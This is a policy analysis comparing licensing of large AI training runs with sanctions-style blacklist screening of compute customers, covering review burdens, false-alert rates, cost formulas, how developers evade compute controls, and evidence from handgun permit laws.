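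Licensing is still possible, because a law can define a training run as all the computing that goes into one released model, or as all the computing a developer uses for training in a year. But a narrow definition misses relevant work, and a broad one requires more applications. Screening doesn't need a definition, because it checks who the customer is, not how they use the chips.

### Seconds for a name, months for a plan

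Software compares a name with a list in far less than a second. A person may need a few minutes to clear an easy alert, or days if the customer has to send documents. A safety review would take much longer, since examiners would have to read the developer's plans, question its staff, inspect its security and judge what the model might be able to do.

No government has run such a scheme for training, so there are no records of how long reviews take. The closest comparison is the November 2026 rule, which gives existing data centres 90 days to obtain a licence. Those applications mainly concern who the customers are, and a full safety review could easily take as long.

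Suppose each application takes five people three months to review, while a bank employee clears an alert in ten minutes. One review then takes as much labour as about 14,000 alerts. An authority that reviewed 34 runs a year would need about 43 examiners, which a government could afford. If a lower threshold brought in 1,000 applications a year, the authority would need 1,250 examiners with unusual skills, or much shorter reviews. These working times are invented, but they show why the number of checks alone is a poor measure of the burden.

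The kinds of check compare as follows.

| Check | Number of checks | Effort per check | Who does it | What makes the total grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name screening | Every customer and owner, and every payment in a bank; repeated when lists change | Less than a second for software; minutes to days for an alert | Bank or compute provider | More customers, more list changes, wider ownership rules |
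| Metering | Every customer with enough chips to reach the threshold | Automatic, unless the purpose is unclear | Compute provider | Lower threshold, faster chips |
| Licence check at the provider | Every run above the threshold | Probably minutes | Compute provider | More large runs |
| Safety review | Every run above the threshold; perhaps 30 to 50 a year in 2028 at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP | Probably weeks or months | Licensing authority | Lower threshold, bigger runs, broader definition of a run |

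Licensing would also come on top of screening. A US provider must obey sanctions whether or not a licensing law exists, so it would still have to check its small customers against the lists. Licensing would add metering for large customers and a review of each large run, but no review of anyone else.

### Can the threshold stay high?

Whether licensing is the lighter burden depends on the threshold. At 10^26 FLOP, an authority would examine a few dozen runs a year, and providers would meter only customers with thousands of chips. At 10^22 FLOP, the authority might receive thousands of applications, and providers would have to monitor as many chip customers as they screen under a blacklist, and more closely.

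A fixed threshold already covers more runs each year because developers use more computing. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. An authority would also have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same capabilities, because algorithms improve. Epoch AI reports estimates of that progress ranging from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. At those rates, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to 10^24 within about 1.4 to 4 years and to 10^22 within about 4 to 12 years. Chips also get faster, so the same amount of computing fits into a smaller building and costs less.

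Proponents reply that the authority can adjust the threshold. Kumar and Manning examine a threshold that moves with the largest model so far. Every three months, a regulator could announce that the rule covers any new model at least a tenth as large as the largest one. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that this would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. An authority could plan its staffing around a number that steady.

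*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 article in the newsletter Transformer, defends using a compute threshold to decide which models to test. If tests find nothing dangerous in one generation of models, the government can raise the threshold before the next. Without a threshold, it would have to require thousands of evaluations of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. The article is about testing models, not licensing training, but a licensing authority would have the same reason to check the largest runs first.

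The rule is weak when tests do find something dangerous. Suppose the largest run so far used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is 5 × 10^25, and the largest run grows fivefold in the following year. The threshold then rises to 2.5 × 10^26. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need a licence in the first year but not in the second, although the model trained in the second year would probably be at least as capable. That is reasonable only if defences have improved by then. The authority would also have to know the size of the largest run, and Epoch notes that frontier developers publish fewer training details than they once did.

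Another reply is to license each developer once instead of licensing each run. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from 12 developers, so 12 licences would have replaced 33. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the models. A developer licence would also cover experiments, restarts and fine-tuning, so no one would have to decide where one run ends. The provider would only need to confirm that the customer held a licence.

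Replacing approval before training with a developer licence saves fewer checks as the threshold falls, because the extra runs increasingly come from developers that have never held a licence. It also gives up part of the reason for licensing. The proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre keep the approval before training, so the developer licence is an additional check.

An authority could combine the two approaches by examining a developer thoroughly once and then reviewing a run only if it was much larger than the developer's previous ones or used a new method. Routine runs would need only a notification. The authority would have to choose the conditions for review well, because Mythos, which came from a reputable developer and was about on trend for its size, might not have triggered one.

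## How many honest customers each rule stops

Honest customers care less about how many checks are run than about whether a check will stop them, and for how long. Under screening, customers who resemble a listed party have to wait until a reviewer clears them, and some lose service altogether because the provider finds them too much trouble. Under licensing, mistakes affect few honest developers, but every developer above the threshold has to wait for a decision.

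### Why most alerts are false

Blacklisted people are so rare among a bank's customers that most alerts are false even when the screening software works well. Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, 20 of them on a blacklist, and its software flags 95% of the listed customers and 1% of everyone else. It will flag 19 listed customers, miss one, and flag about 10,000 customers who are on no list, so only about one alert in 527 is correct.

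The software makes a mistake about only 1% of honest customers, yet 99.8% of its alerts are mistakes. Both figures are correct, because there are so many honest customers that even a hundredth of them far outnumber the 19 real matches. In general,

share of alerts that are right = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b)),

where b is the share of customers who are listed, s is the share of listed customers that the software flags, and f is the share of honest customers that it flags. In the example b is only 0.00002. Raising s from 95% to 100% would find one more listed customer and leave the proportions almost unchanged.

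Lowering f helps more. If the software flags only 0.1% of honest customers, reviewers have about a tenth of the work, but only 19 of the roughly 1,019 alerts (1.9%) are right. For half of the alerts to be right, the software could flag only about one honest customer in 53,000. The usual way to lower f is to raise the cut-off score, but that also lowers s.

Screening can be a good rule even when a high share of its alerts are false. At the earlier figure of ten minutes per alert, clearing all 10,019 would take about 1,670 hours, roughly one employee's working year, and the bank would find 19 listed customers. Many governments would consider that a small expense. The harm to honest customers depends on what the bank does with their money while it reviews the alerts.

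### What payment companies and regulators report

The clearest figures on false alerts concern instant euro payments, which must arrive within ten seconds. The European Commission collected these figures from payment companies for an impact assessment in October 2022. Between 0.4% and 9.4% of cross-border instant payments raised an alert, and up to 99.8% of those alerts were false. Since nobody can investigate an alert in ten seconds, the company usually rejects the payment or sends it as an ordinary transfer. Each percentage point of rejected payments meant about 150,000 payments that did not reach the recipient.

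The comparable rate for ordinary transfers was close to zero. The companies have until the next business day to complete those, so a reviewer can clear most alerts before the customer notices. The harm from a false alert therefore depends heavily on how fast the customer needs an answer.

These figures come from the companies, which wanted simpler screening rules and so had some reason to stress the problem. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2022) proposed that each company check its own clients against the sanctions lists at least once a day, so that it would no longer need to screen each payment between clients whose banks had already checked them. A bank knows its own client's birth date but may know little more than the name of the person at the other end of a payment.

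Screening at British financial firms rarely finds a listed customer. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, collects yearly returns on financial crime from many firms. Of the firms that screened, 95% had found no true match among their customers since 2022, and 98% had found none among their payments, according to the FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026). At those firms, every alert in that period was either false or a real match that a reviewer wrongly dismissed. The FCA found cases of wrongful dismissal, so the true number of listed customers is probably somewhat higher than the number found.

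The FCA also tested firms' software. When a name matched the UK Sanctions List exactly, 90% of the alerts identified the right party, and when the spelling differed slightly, 75% did. These results are consistent with the Commission's 99.8% because the FCA tested the software on sanctioned names, so most alerts had a real target. Almost none of a bank's ordinary customers are sanctioned, so the same software produces mostly false alerts on them.

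About 44% of firms told the regulator that they resolve an alert on a customer's name within one working day on average, but over a quarter said they take three to five days. An earlier FCA review, *Sanctions systems and controls* (2023), covered more than 90 firms after the wave of sanctions that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and found that many had large backlogs of alerts. In many cases the firm had limited its own risk by blocking the account or payment as soon as the alert appeared. That is sensible for the firm, but an honest customer stays blocked until someone reviews the alert.

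The 2023 review found that some firms had set their software to be too sensitive, which produced many false alerts and further strained busy teams. Others had set it so loosely that small variations in a name let sanctioned people through. Too many false alerts can also lead tired or hurried reviewers to miss real matches. In a case from the 2026 review, analysts at a wholesale bank who were under pressure to meet internal targets skipped a required step and missed signs that some salary payments related to ships linked to sanctioned people.

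Better software could considerably reduce false alerts. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025, both of the Federal Reserve) compared language models with the usual fuzzy matching. It paired each of 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists with an identical copy, a random entry, a rewritten version, and a similar one that belonged to somebody else. On average, the larger language models produced 92% fewer false matches than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more true ones.

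The language models were also more than 10,000 times slower, taking about three minutes for 400 comparisons that the fuzzy methods finished in seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield sent only the doubtful cases to a language model, which reduced the time by 45% without losing accuracy. That may still be too slow for payments, but it would be fast enough for opening an account.

Half of the pairs in their test were true matches, whereas in a bank almost none are. If the 92% reduction held there, the invented bank would still have about 800 false alerts and about 19 correct ones, so about 98% of its alerts would be false. The test also left out people's names and used entries from ten countries that write in the Roman alphabet. The most common original languages on OFAC's lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi, and a name from these languages can have many spellings in the Roman alphabet.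 Honest people with such names probably receive more than their share of false alerts.

Screening would be easier for a compute provider than for a bank. If the provider had 10,000 customers and its software flagged 1% of them, it would have 100 alerts to clear. Most of its customers for AI chips are organisations, and it can clear an alert on an organisation in minutes by checking the registration number. A company that negotiates for weeks over a large cluster would hardly notice a review of a day or two, but someone who wants to rent one chip for an afternoon would, as would the sender of an instant payment.

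### TransUnion v. Ramirez

An alert does the most harm when someone acts on it without checking. In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car on credit from a Nissan dealer in Dublin, California. The dealer refused because his name had been matched to the government's "terrorist list", though it was only similar to a name on the list (Los Angeles Times, *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled*, 2021).

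The information came from TransUnion, which sells reports on people's credit history to businesses. Its report on Ramirez carried the alert "INPUT NAME MATCHES NAME ON THE OFAC DATABASE", according to the legal publisher JD Supra. PastPaperHero's study guide *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* explains that TransUnion compared only first and last names. Checking birth dates could have ruled out the match. Ramirez and his wife bought the car in her name.

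Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files contained such alerts. A jury awarded them $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to $40 million. In 2021 the Supreme Court overturned the award because most of the group had not suffered a concrete harm and so had no right to sue for damages. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses during the seven months the case covered, according to Midpage's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. The alerts on the other 6,332 had stayed in its own files.

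The Court was deciding who could sue, and the alerts on the other 6,332 people were no more accurate. But the distinction is useful for counting, because an alert stops or delays an honest customer only when a business acts on it. The 1,853 people, about 265 a month, are closer to the number of honest customers at risk of refusal than the 8,185 are. Even that figure does not measure how many people sellers turned away.

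A provider that screens its own customers can ask them for documents before it acts, which the dealer apparently did not do. The danger is greater if providers buy ready-made warnings from a vendor or share lists of customers they have refused, because one wrong entry could then lead several cloud companies to refuse the same start-up. Banks already supplement the official lists with names of their own. The FCA describes firms and vendors that keep internal lists of parties they suspect of links to sanctioned people, and regards this as good practice. Such lists may well catch more evaders, but an honest company on an internal list has no published entry that it can ask the government to correct.

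### Customers that banks stop serving

Alert statistics leave out the honest customers whom a bank decides not to serve. Banks call this *de-risking*. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FACT SHEET* (2023) defines it as ending or restricting business with broad categories of customers instead of managing each customer's risk. The fact sheet accompanied a national strategy on de-risking that Congress ordered in 2020.

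The Treasury considers profitability the primary factor in these decisions. A bank will keep a customer only if the income exceeds the cost of checking the customer plus expected fines. Suppose a small money-transfer shop brings in $5,000 a year, but reviewing its payments costs the bank $6,000. The bank loses money on the account even if it is sure the shop is honest. It can avoid this loss by closing the accounts of all such shops, and then it doesn't need to raise any alerts on them.

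Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation but Lists Steps* (2023) criticised the Treasury's strategy for explaining too little about causes. "Profitability" and "fear of regulators" are hard to separate as causes, because strict rules make a customer less profitable by adding to the cost of serving it.

The Treasury was most concerned about three groups of customers, according to Family Wealth Report's *Compliance Corner* (2023): small and medium-sized money-transfer companies, non-profit organisations working in risky countries, and foreign banks that send few payments through American ones. In a speech that May, the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2023) warned that de-risking blocks humanitarian aid and disaster relief and makes it harder for individuals to send money abroad. De-risking can also defeat the purpose of screening, because it can push financial activity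 outside the regulated system, where national security risks increase (*US Policy Landscape on De-Risking and Debanking*).

The risk that compute providers will drop honest customers to save on paperwork depends mainly on the threshold for checks. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, providers would check only customers who spend tens of millions of dollars, and few would drop customers that large. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have applied identity checks to foreign accounts of every size. Verifying a student abroad who rents a server for $20 a month can easily cost more than she pays, so some providers would probably have stopped accepting small foreign customers.

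The November 2026 rule may have a similar effect on larger customers. A data centre with one Chinese customer below the threshold may find it simpler to end the contract than to track the total and answer its suppliers' questions. Under licensing, a provider that fears a penalty for underestimating the size of a run might also refuse every unlicensed customer who comes within 20% of the licensing threshold.

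An honest customer that a provider drops in this way is in one respect worse off than a licence applicant, because no authority has to consider its case and it may not learn the reason.

### Sixty large runs and one wrong record

Far fewer honest customers would run into the provider's mistakes under a licensing rule. Suppose that in one year 60 customers order training runs above the threshold, and 58 of them hold licences. If the provider wrongly stops 2% of the licensed runs because of a faulty record, such as an expiry date that nobody updated or a licence in the parent company's name, it would stop 1.16 runs, or about one honest developer a year.

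The two customers without licences may be dangerous, or they may be honest newcomers. The licensed developer can resolve its problem by asking the authority to confirm the licence, but an honest newcomer has to apply and wait.

The bank's 10,000 false alerts far exceed the provider's mostly because the bank checks many more people. If the provider screened the same 60 customers against a blacklist with software that flags 1% of honest names, it could expect 0.6 false alerts, fewer than under the licence check. For the largest runs, the provider would make few mistakes under either rule.

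The same data error can have opposite effects under the two rules, however. The FCA found in tests that titles within a name could push a match score below the cut-off, and that some names were too long for the software. Such an error can let a sanctioned party through screening, but it would stop an honest developer in a licence check that relied on names, because the provider would fail to find its licence.

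The 2% is a guess, because nobody has operated licence checks for training runs. Banks handle sanctions licences, which can, for instance, let a sanctioned person pay for basic needs. The FCA lists failures to meet the terms of these licences among the main causes of suspected breaches, so licence records cause trouble in practice. But those failures mostly let money move when it should have stayed frozen, so they don't directly show how often a licence check would stop an honest customer.

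### The cost of waiting

The larger burden of licensing is that every honest applicant must wait before starting a run. If a review takes 30 days, the 58 licensed developers together wait 1,740 days. Real reviews could take longer, and a 90-day review would triple the total.

The wait costs most when chips stand idle. Assume that a chip costs $2 an hour to rent. A developer with 100,000 idle chips then loses

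100,000 chips × 24 hours × $2 = $4.8 million a day,

or $144 million over 30 days. With 10,000 chips, as in the earlier examples, the loss would be $14.4 million. A run that keeps 100,000 chips busy for 90 days at 40% utilisation uses about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so the higher figure applies only to very large runs.

Often the chips would not be idle while a developer waits for a licence. The developer can apply while the provider is still building the cluster or while its own researchers are still testing small versions of the model. Chips already running can serve users in the meantime. A provider may also be able to rent the chips to somebody else for a month, or write a contract that starts only when the licence arrives. In these cases the developer loses much less than $4.8 million a day, and if it plans well it may lose almost nothing.

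Chips are more likely to stand idle when a company has built a cluster for one run, when its rental contract has a fixed start date, or when the authority takes longer than it announced. A licence that needs renewal during a run could be especially expensive, because the developer would have to stop with all its chips reserved, and they could not easily do other work for a few days.

Delay also causes losses beyond the price of the idle chips. The developer pays its staff during the wait and releases the model a month later than planned, possibly after a competitor. Customers wait a month longer for the model's benefits. Waiting is harder for a start-up with six months of money than for a large company that can work on something else. The loss from a late release is harder to estimate than the price of idle chips, but it may be larger.

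### When the delay is worth it

Whether the authority should impose this delay depends on what a run might do if nobody examined it, and the earlier formula for comparing licensing with screening applies here too. Assume for now that the review catches every harmful run and that screening catches none. If an unexamined run has a chance *p* of causing harm *H*, and the delay costs an honest run *C*, licensing is worth it when

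pH > (1 − p)C.

The two sides are equal when

p = C / (H + C).

If a harmful run would cause $1 trillion in damage (H) and delaying a run costs $144 million (C), the delay is worth its cost when more than about 0.014% of runs (p), or one in about 6,900, would be harmful. This threshold depends heavily on the size of the harm and the number of idle chips.

| Harm from one bad run | Break-even p with 10,000 idle chips (C = $14.4 million) | Break-even p with 100,000 idle chips (C = $144 million) |
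|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.4% | 12.6% |
| $100 billion | 0.014% | 0.14% |
| $1 trillion | 0.0014% | 0.014% |

At the break-even point in the main example, the authority would delay about 6,900 honest developers for each harmful run it stopped. More than 99.98% of those delayed would be honest, which is higher than the share of alerts that were false in the invented bank. The rule would still cost no more than it saved, so the proportion of honest people among those stopped is a poor measure of whether a rule is justified.

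The assumption that the review catches every harmful run favours licensing. If it catches only half of them, the break-even p doubles to about 0.029%, and if it catches a tenth, the break-even p rises to about 0.14%. It rises in the same way if screening would have stopped some of the runs anyway, or if a refused developer trains the model in another country. If examiners cannot tell harmful runs from harmless ones and approve them all, the delay prevents no harm, however large p and H are.

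Assuming the chips stay idle has the opposite effect. If a developer finds other work for them on all but three of the 30 days, C falls to $14.4 million and the break-even p to 0.0014%, or one run in about 69,000. Other losses from a late release would raise both again.

The formula also assumes that the authority eventually approves every honest developer, so their only cost is the delay. If it instead refused 2% of honest runs, each worth $1 billion to its developer, the average cost per honest run would rise by $20 million, and the break-even p would rise only slightly, to 0.016%. An overcautious authority that refused 20% would add $200 million per honest run, which is more than the cost of the delay.

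The formula adds up losses that different people bear. Developers bear the losses from delay, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a bad run. Developers may therefore oppose a licence that is worth having overall, and officials may underestimate the losses from delay because they do not bear them.

### Why false-alert figures do not settle the question

The figures on sanctions screening measure how often payers and customers resemble people on a list. They help a bank choose a cut-off score and decide how many reviewers it needs. They do not measure how often a training run produces a dangerous model (p in the formula) or how much damage that model would do (H). Supporters of licensing and supporters of screening disagree mainly about these two quantities.

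Experience could narrow down p, but only slowly. As a rule of thumb, if *n* similar runs have all ended without harm, one can be 95% confident that the chance of harm per run is below about 3/n. Epoch AI lists 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and none has caused a trillion-dollar disaster. That would put the upper limit on p at about 9%, far above the break-even value of 0.014%. Showing that p is below 0.014% would take about 21,000 harmless runs, or some 600 years at the rate of 34 new runs a year above 10^26 FLOP that the forecasts suggest for 2028.

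Even that calculation assumes that future runs will resemble past ones, but supporters of licensing worry about models that can do things no earlier model could. Opponents can reply that a danger nobody has observed should not justify a burden that would certainly fall on every developer. Neither argument depends on how accurately a bank's software matches names.

The two sides can accept the same costs and still disagree widely about licensing because they differ on the probability of harm. With 100,000 idle chips, someone who thinks one large run in a hundred would be harmful should support licensing if the harm is more than about $14 billion. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million should support it only if the harm exceeds $144 trillion, which is more than the world economy produces in a year. Scher and colleagues, who worry about extinction, would consider even that estimate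 of the harm too low.

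## How each rule changes evasion

How much harm either rule prevents also depends on whether dangerous developers obey it. A developer that expects a refusal can try to hide whatever the provider checks, which differs between the two rules.

Under a blacklist, the evader has to hide its identity. It can set up a new company, buy through an intermediary or put somebody else's name on the contract. Under licensing, a new name is not enough, because the provider refuses every customer without a licence. The evader has to hide the size of the run, its location or what the chips are doing. It could also apply for a licence through a front company, but the front would have to satisfy an examiner.

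Evading a rule makes sense for the evader when

V > E + q × F,

where *V* is what the forbidden computing is worth to it, *E* is the extra cost of hiding, *q* is the chance that somebody catches it, and *F* is what it loses if that happens. An evader will use the cheapest route available, so *E* is the cost of the weakest point in the system. Closing one route does little if another stays open at a similar price.

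### Shell companies, intermediaries and rented chips

A shell company costs little and takes days to register. Egan and Heim report that such companies have made it hard for the US Treasury's financial-crime unit to enforce its rules. They hoped that requiring US companies to report their real owners, starting in January 2024, would help, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Egan and Heim had expected determined parties to keep hiding their identities even with this rule, and suggested that officials investigate and spot-check the few customers who order very large amounts of computing.

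Many Chinese companies could rent the chips abroad under their own names, so they did not need to hide. The National Law Review article describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips after the United States restricted sales to China. An October 2023 rule barred exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention renting. Data centres in the region therefore bought chips and sold computing time to Chinese customers.

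INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta in this way. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation of the deal and reports that lawyers consider it legal. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. Aivres then sold 32 racks of servers for around $100 million to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat, which had already secured INF Tech as a customer, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. PC Gamer describes the chips as reaching China, but Tom's Hardware reports that a company in Jakarta operates them, so presumably only access to them reached China.

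The Chinese company Inspur, which the United States blacklisted in 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent. A name check on Aivres would find nothing, and even the suspended US rule on majority-owned affiliates would not apply to a one-third stake.

Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), which also relied on the Wall Street Journal, reports that ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, was working with a Southeast Asian company, Aolani Cloud, to install about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia. The hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion. By the National Law Review's figures for these chips, that is over 100 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule, which now covers such arrangements, compared with about seven times for INF Tech's chips.

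Developers can easily carry data abroad. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build models in data centres there and take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the report (Fortune, 2025).

Renting compute abroad under one's own name defeats both national blacklists and national licensing rules. Hiding the real user behind an intermediary is a separate problem, and investigators in several countries suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company founded in 2023, of doing this. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that the company won Nvidia's approval within four days of its creation and became the chipmaker's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg also reports that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked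 to Megaspeed's founder.

Singapore suspects that servers exported to Malaysia were sent elsewhere, contrary to what the exporter declared. Malaysia is checking whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary, Speedmatrix, re-exported chips without a permit. Speedmatrix could import chips without one, but Malaysia has required a permit to re-export them since July 2025 (The Korea Times, *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*, 2026). Indonesian police raided another Megaspeed subsidiary after the FBI asked for help tracing Nvidia chips, and found empty server racks (Soeriaatmadja, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations in these investigations.

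The United States put Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, on its trade blacklist, and the data-centre operator DayOne then cut ties with it, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). So the blacklist worked once the right company was on it, about three years after Megaspeed began. A licence check would have made Megaspeed's customers prove they had permission from the start. But it would not have found chips that had been moved out of the data centre, because a provider can check only the computing it supplies.

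### Structuring under the Bank Secrecy Act

The longest record of people hiding amounts comes from American banks, which must report cash transactions above $10,000. The turning point came in 1985, when the Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to not reporting about $1.2 billion in cash shipments to and from foreign banks and was fined $500,000. As banks began to file reports, customers began splitting their deposits to keep each below $10,000.

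The law placed the duty to report on the bank. A customer who kept each deposit small arguably did not cause the bank to miss a required report, so some appeals courts threw out convictions. Congress responded with the Money Laundering Control Act of 1986, which made structuring a federal crime. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, to which Egan and Heim attribute the offence, only extended it.

Waldemar Ratzlaf, who owed a Nevada casino $160,000, paid part of the debt with cashier's cheques bought from several banks, each for less than $10,000. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction for structuring because the government had not proved that he knew it was illegal. Congress removed the requirement to prove such knowledge the same year.

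This made prosecution easier but also exposed honest people to it. A shopkeeper may deposit $9,000 at a time because her insurance covers no more, or because she wants to spare the bank a form. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that the Internal Revenue Service had enforced the structuring laws mainly against people whose money came from legal sources. Congress restricted seizures under those laws in 2019.

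Banks must also add up a customer's cash transactions within one day and report suspicious patterns below the threshold. A compute provider could do the same for its own customers, and Egan and Heim would make it responsible for recognising when one company poses as several. Providers would have to compare records to catch a customer who buys from several of them. US antitrust law may restrict such sharing, so Egan and Heim want the authorities to publish guidance. They note that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have already said that well-designed sharing of cyber-threat information is unlikely to cause antitrust problems.

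Money is easier to split than a training run. Ten deposits of $9,000 are worth as much as one of $90,000, but the parts of a training run have to exchange results to produce a single model.

### What it costs to split a training run

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimated how much a developer would have to spend to exceed various thresholds using only small sites unknown to any authority. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, like Scher and colleagues, and tested the developer against their limit of 16 H100s for an unmonitored cluster. His simulator allowed training runs of up to two years.

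| Threshold | Where it appears | Estimated hardware cost | Size of an efficient ordinary run that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban proposed by Scher and colleagues | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act, which requires safety evaluations | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53, which requires transparency and incident reports | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

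Evasion looks less attractive in the last column than in the third. An evader who spends $3.8 billion gets a model about as good as one from an efficient run a fifth of that size. At 10^25 FLOP, splitting the run costs about three times as much as doing it in one place. Rahman concludes that the expense is unattractive at present, but that developers might pay it if regulation blocked the ordinary route.

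A company that can fund a frontier run could easily afford the $1.6 million needed to evade a limit of 10^24 FLOP, so that limit would depend almost entirely on catching evaders. The authority has to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, which would move the limit towards the range where hiding is cheapest.

The estimates above 10^25 FLOP rest on a long extrapolation. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the lowest threshold in the table. Rahman fitted his main efficiency estimates to experiments with much smaller models and at most 16 copies of the model, while some of his scenarios involve hundreds or thousands of copies. He also assumed that the evader has plenty of good training data and is willing to run the operation for years. He considers the conclusion that split runs can cross the thresholds robust, but he is much less sure of the exact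 costs above 10^26 FLOP.

Rahman also assessed countermeasures, concluding that monitoring internet traffic would achieve very little and that limiting everyone's internet speed would burden the public. He recommends registering chips and checking their location, rewarding whistleblowers, and inspecting suspicious sites at short notice. He would also require registration of any cluster whose chips have more than a certain amount of memory, even if they are slow. He estimates that this would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run by about half and that the evader would need roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality.

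More sites mean more purchases, more buildings and more employees who might report the operation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties, and the Senate has passed a bill to create similar rewards for reporting chip smuggling. Rahman expects whistleblowing to work well against private evaders and poorly against a foreign government, whose employees have less to gain from talking to American officials. He rates chip registration as highly effective against private evaders and moderately effective against states.

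### Data centres that nobody declares

An evader could also train at a single hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. A data centre that draws this much power needs large cooling towers, which are unusual on a building of its size. In the analysis they rely on, software that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that threshold.

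The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. Electricity records don't help much at that scale either, because millions of businesses use about as much power.

Yet a site with 1,000 chips would perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, assuming the earlier round figure of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation. A licensing authority with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would therefore have to find sites that satellites probably cannot distinguish from ordinary buildings.

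Sales records cover more chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI had identified buildings housing only 15% of all the chips, though it had looked only for large buildings.

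If 10,000 of the missing million chips were in one place, they could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the larger ones would be hard to conceal. They acknowledge that their 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and that intelligence agencies may see more.

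### Reversing the default for handguns

Nobody has measured what happens when a government switches from blacklist screening to licensing for AI, but several US states have made a similar switch for handguns. Under federal law, a licensed dealer checks the buyer against records of people who may not own a gun, such as those with felony convictions. If the FBI hasn't answered after three business days, the dealer may usually complete the sale. In 2015, after this period had run out, a man bought the pistol he used to kill nine people at a church in Charleston. The FBI later said that his record should have stopped the sale.

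Some states instead require the buyer to get a permit first, usually from the police. If the police have not answered, the dealer cannot sell. Connecticut introduced such a law in October 1995 and Missouri repealed its own in August 2007, so researchers could study the effects of both adopting and repealing a permit law.

Rudolph, Stuart and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Connecticut's Permit-to-Purchase Handgun Law and Homicides*, compared Connecticut with a weighted mix of other states whose gun homicide rates had moved like Connecticut's before 1995. Over the next ten years, Connecticut's gun homicide rate was about 40% lower than the mix's. Homicides by other means did not fall, which suggests that the cause was related to guns.

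*Effects of the Repeal of Missouri's Handgun Purchaser Licensing Law on Homicides* (Webster, Crifasi and Vernick, 2014) compared Missouri with other states after the repeal. In death certificate data up to 2010, the repeal was associated with a 23% rise in the gun homicide rate, and police data up to 2012 gave 16%. McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues (2020) used data up to 2017 and estimated a 28% fall in gun homicides in Connecticut and a 47% rise in Missouri. They found no clear fall in Maryland and Pennsylvania, which had extended background checks to more handgun sales without requiring a permit.

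The estimates vary widely, which is one reason for caution. Critics of the Connecticut study argue that ten years was a convenient place to stop, and the synthetic state relied heavily on Rhode Island, where a few killings can move the rate. Connecticut also raised the minimum age for buying a handgun to 21 and required safety training, so the effect may not come from the reversed default. Missouri expanded the right to use force in self-defence at the same time as it repealed its permit law. In 2018 the RAND Corporation, a research institute that reviews studies of gun laws, rated the evidence on permits and homicide inconclusive.

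The comparison with AI is partial. The studies count deaths rather than attempts to evade the law, and they cannot separate the effect of the default rule from that of fingerprinting, firearms training or a visit to the police station. There are also far more gun buyers than large AI training runs, which number in the dozens each year.

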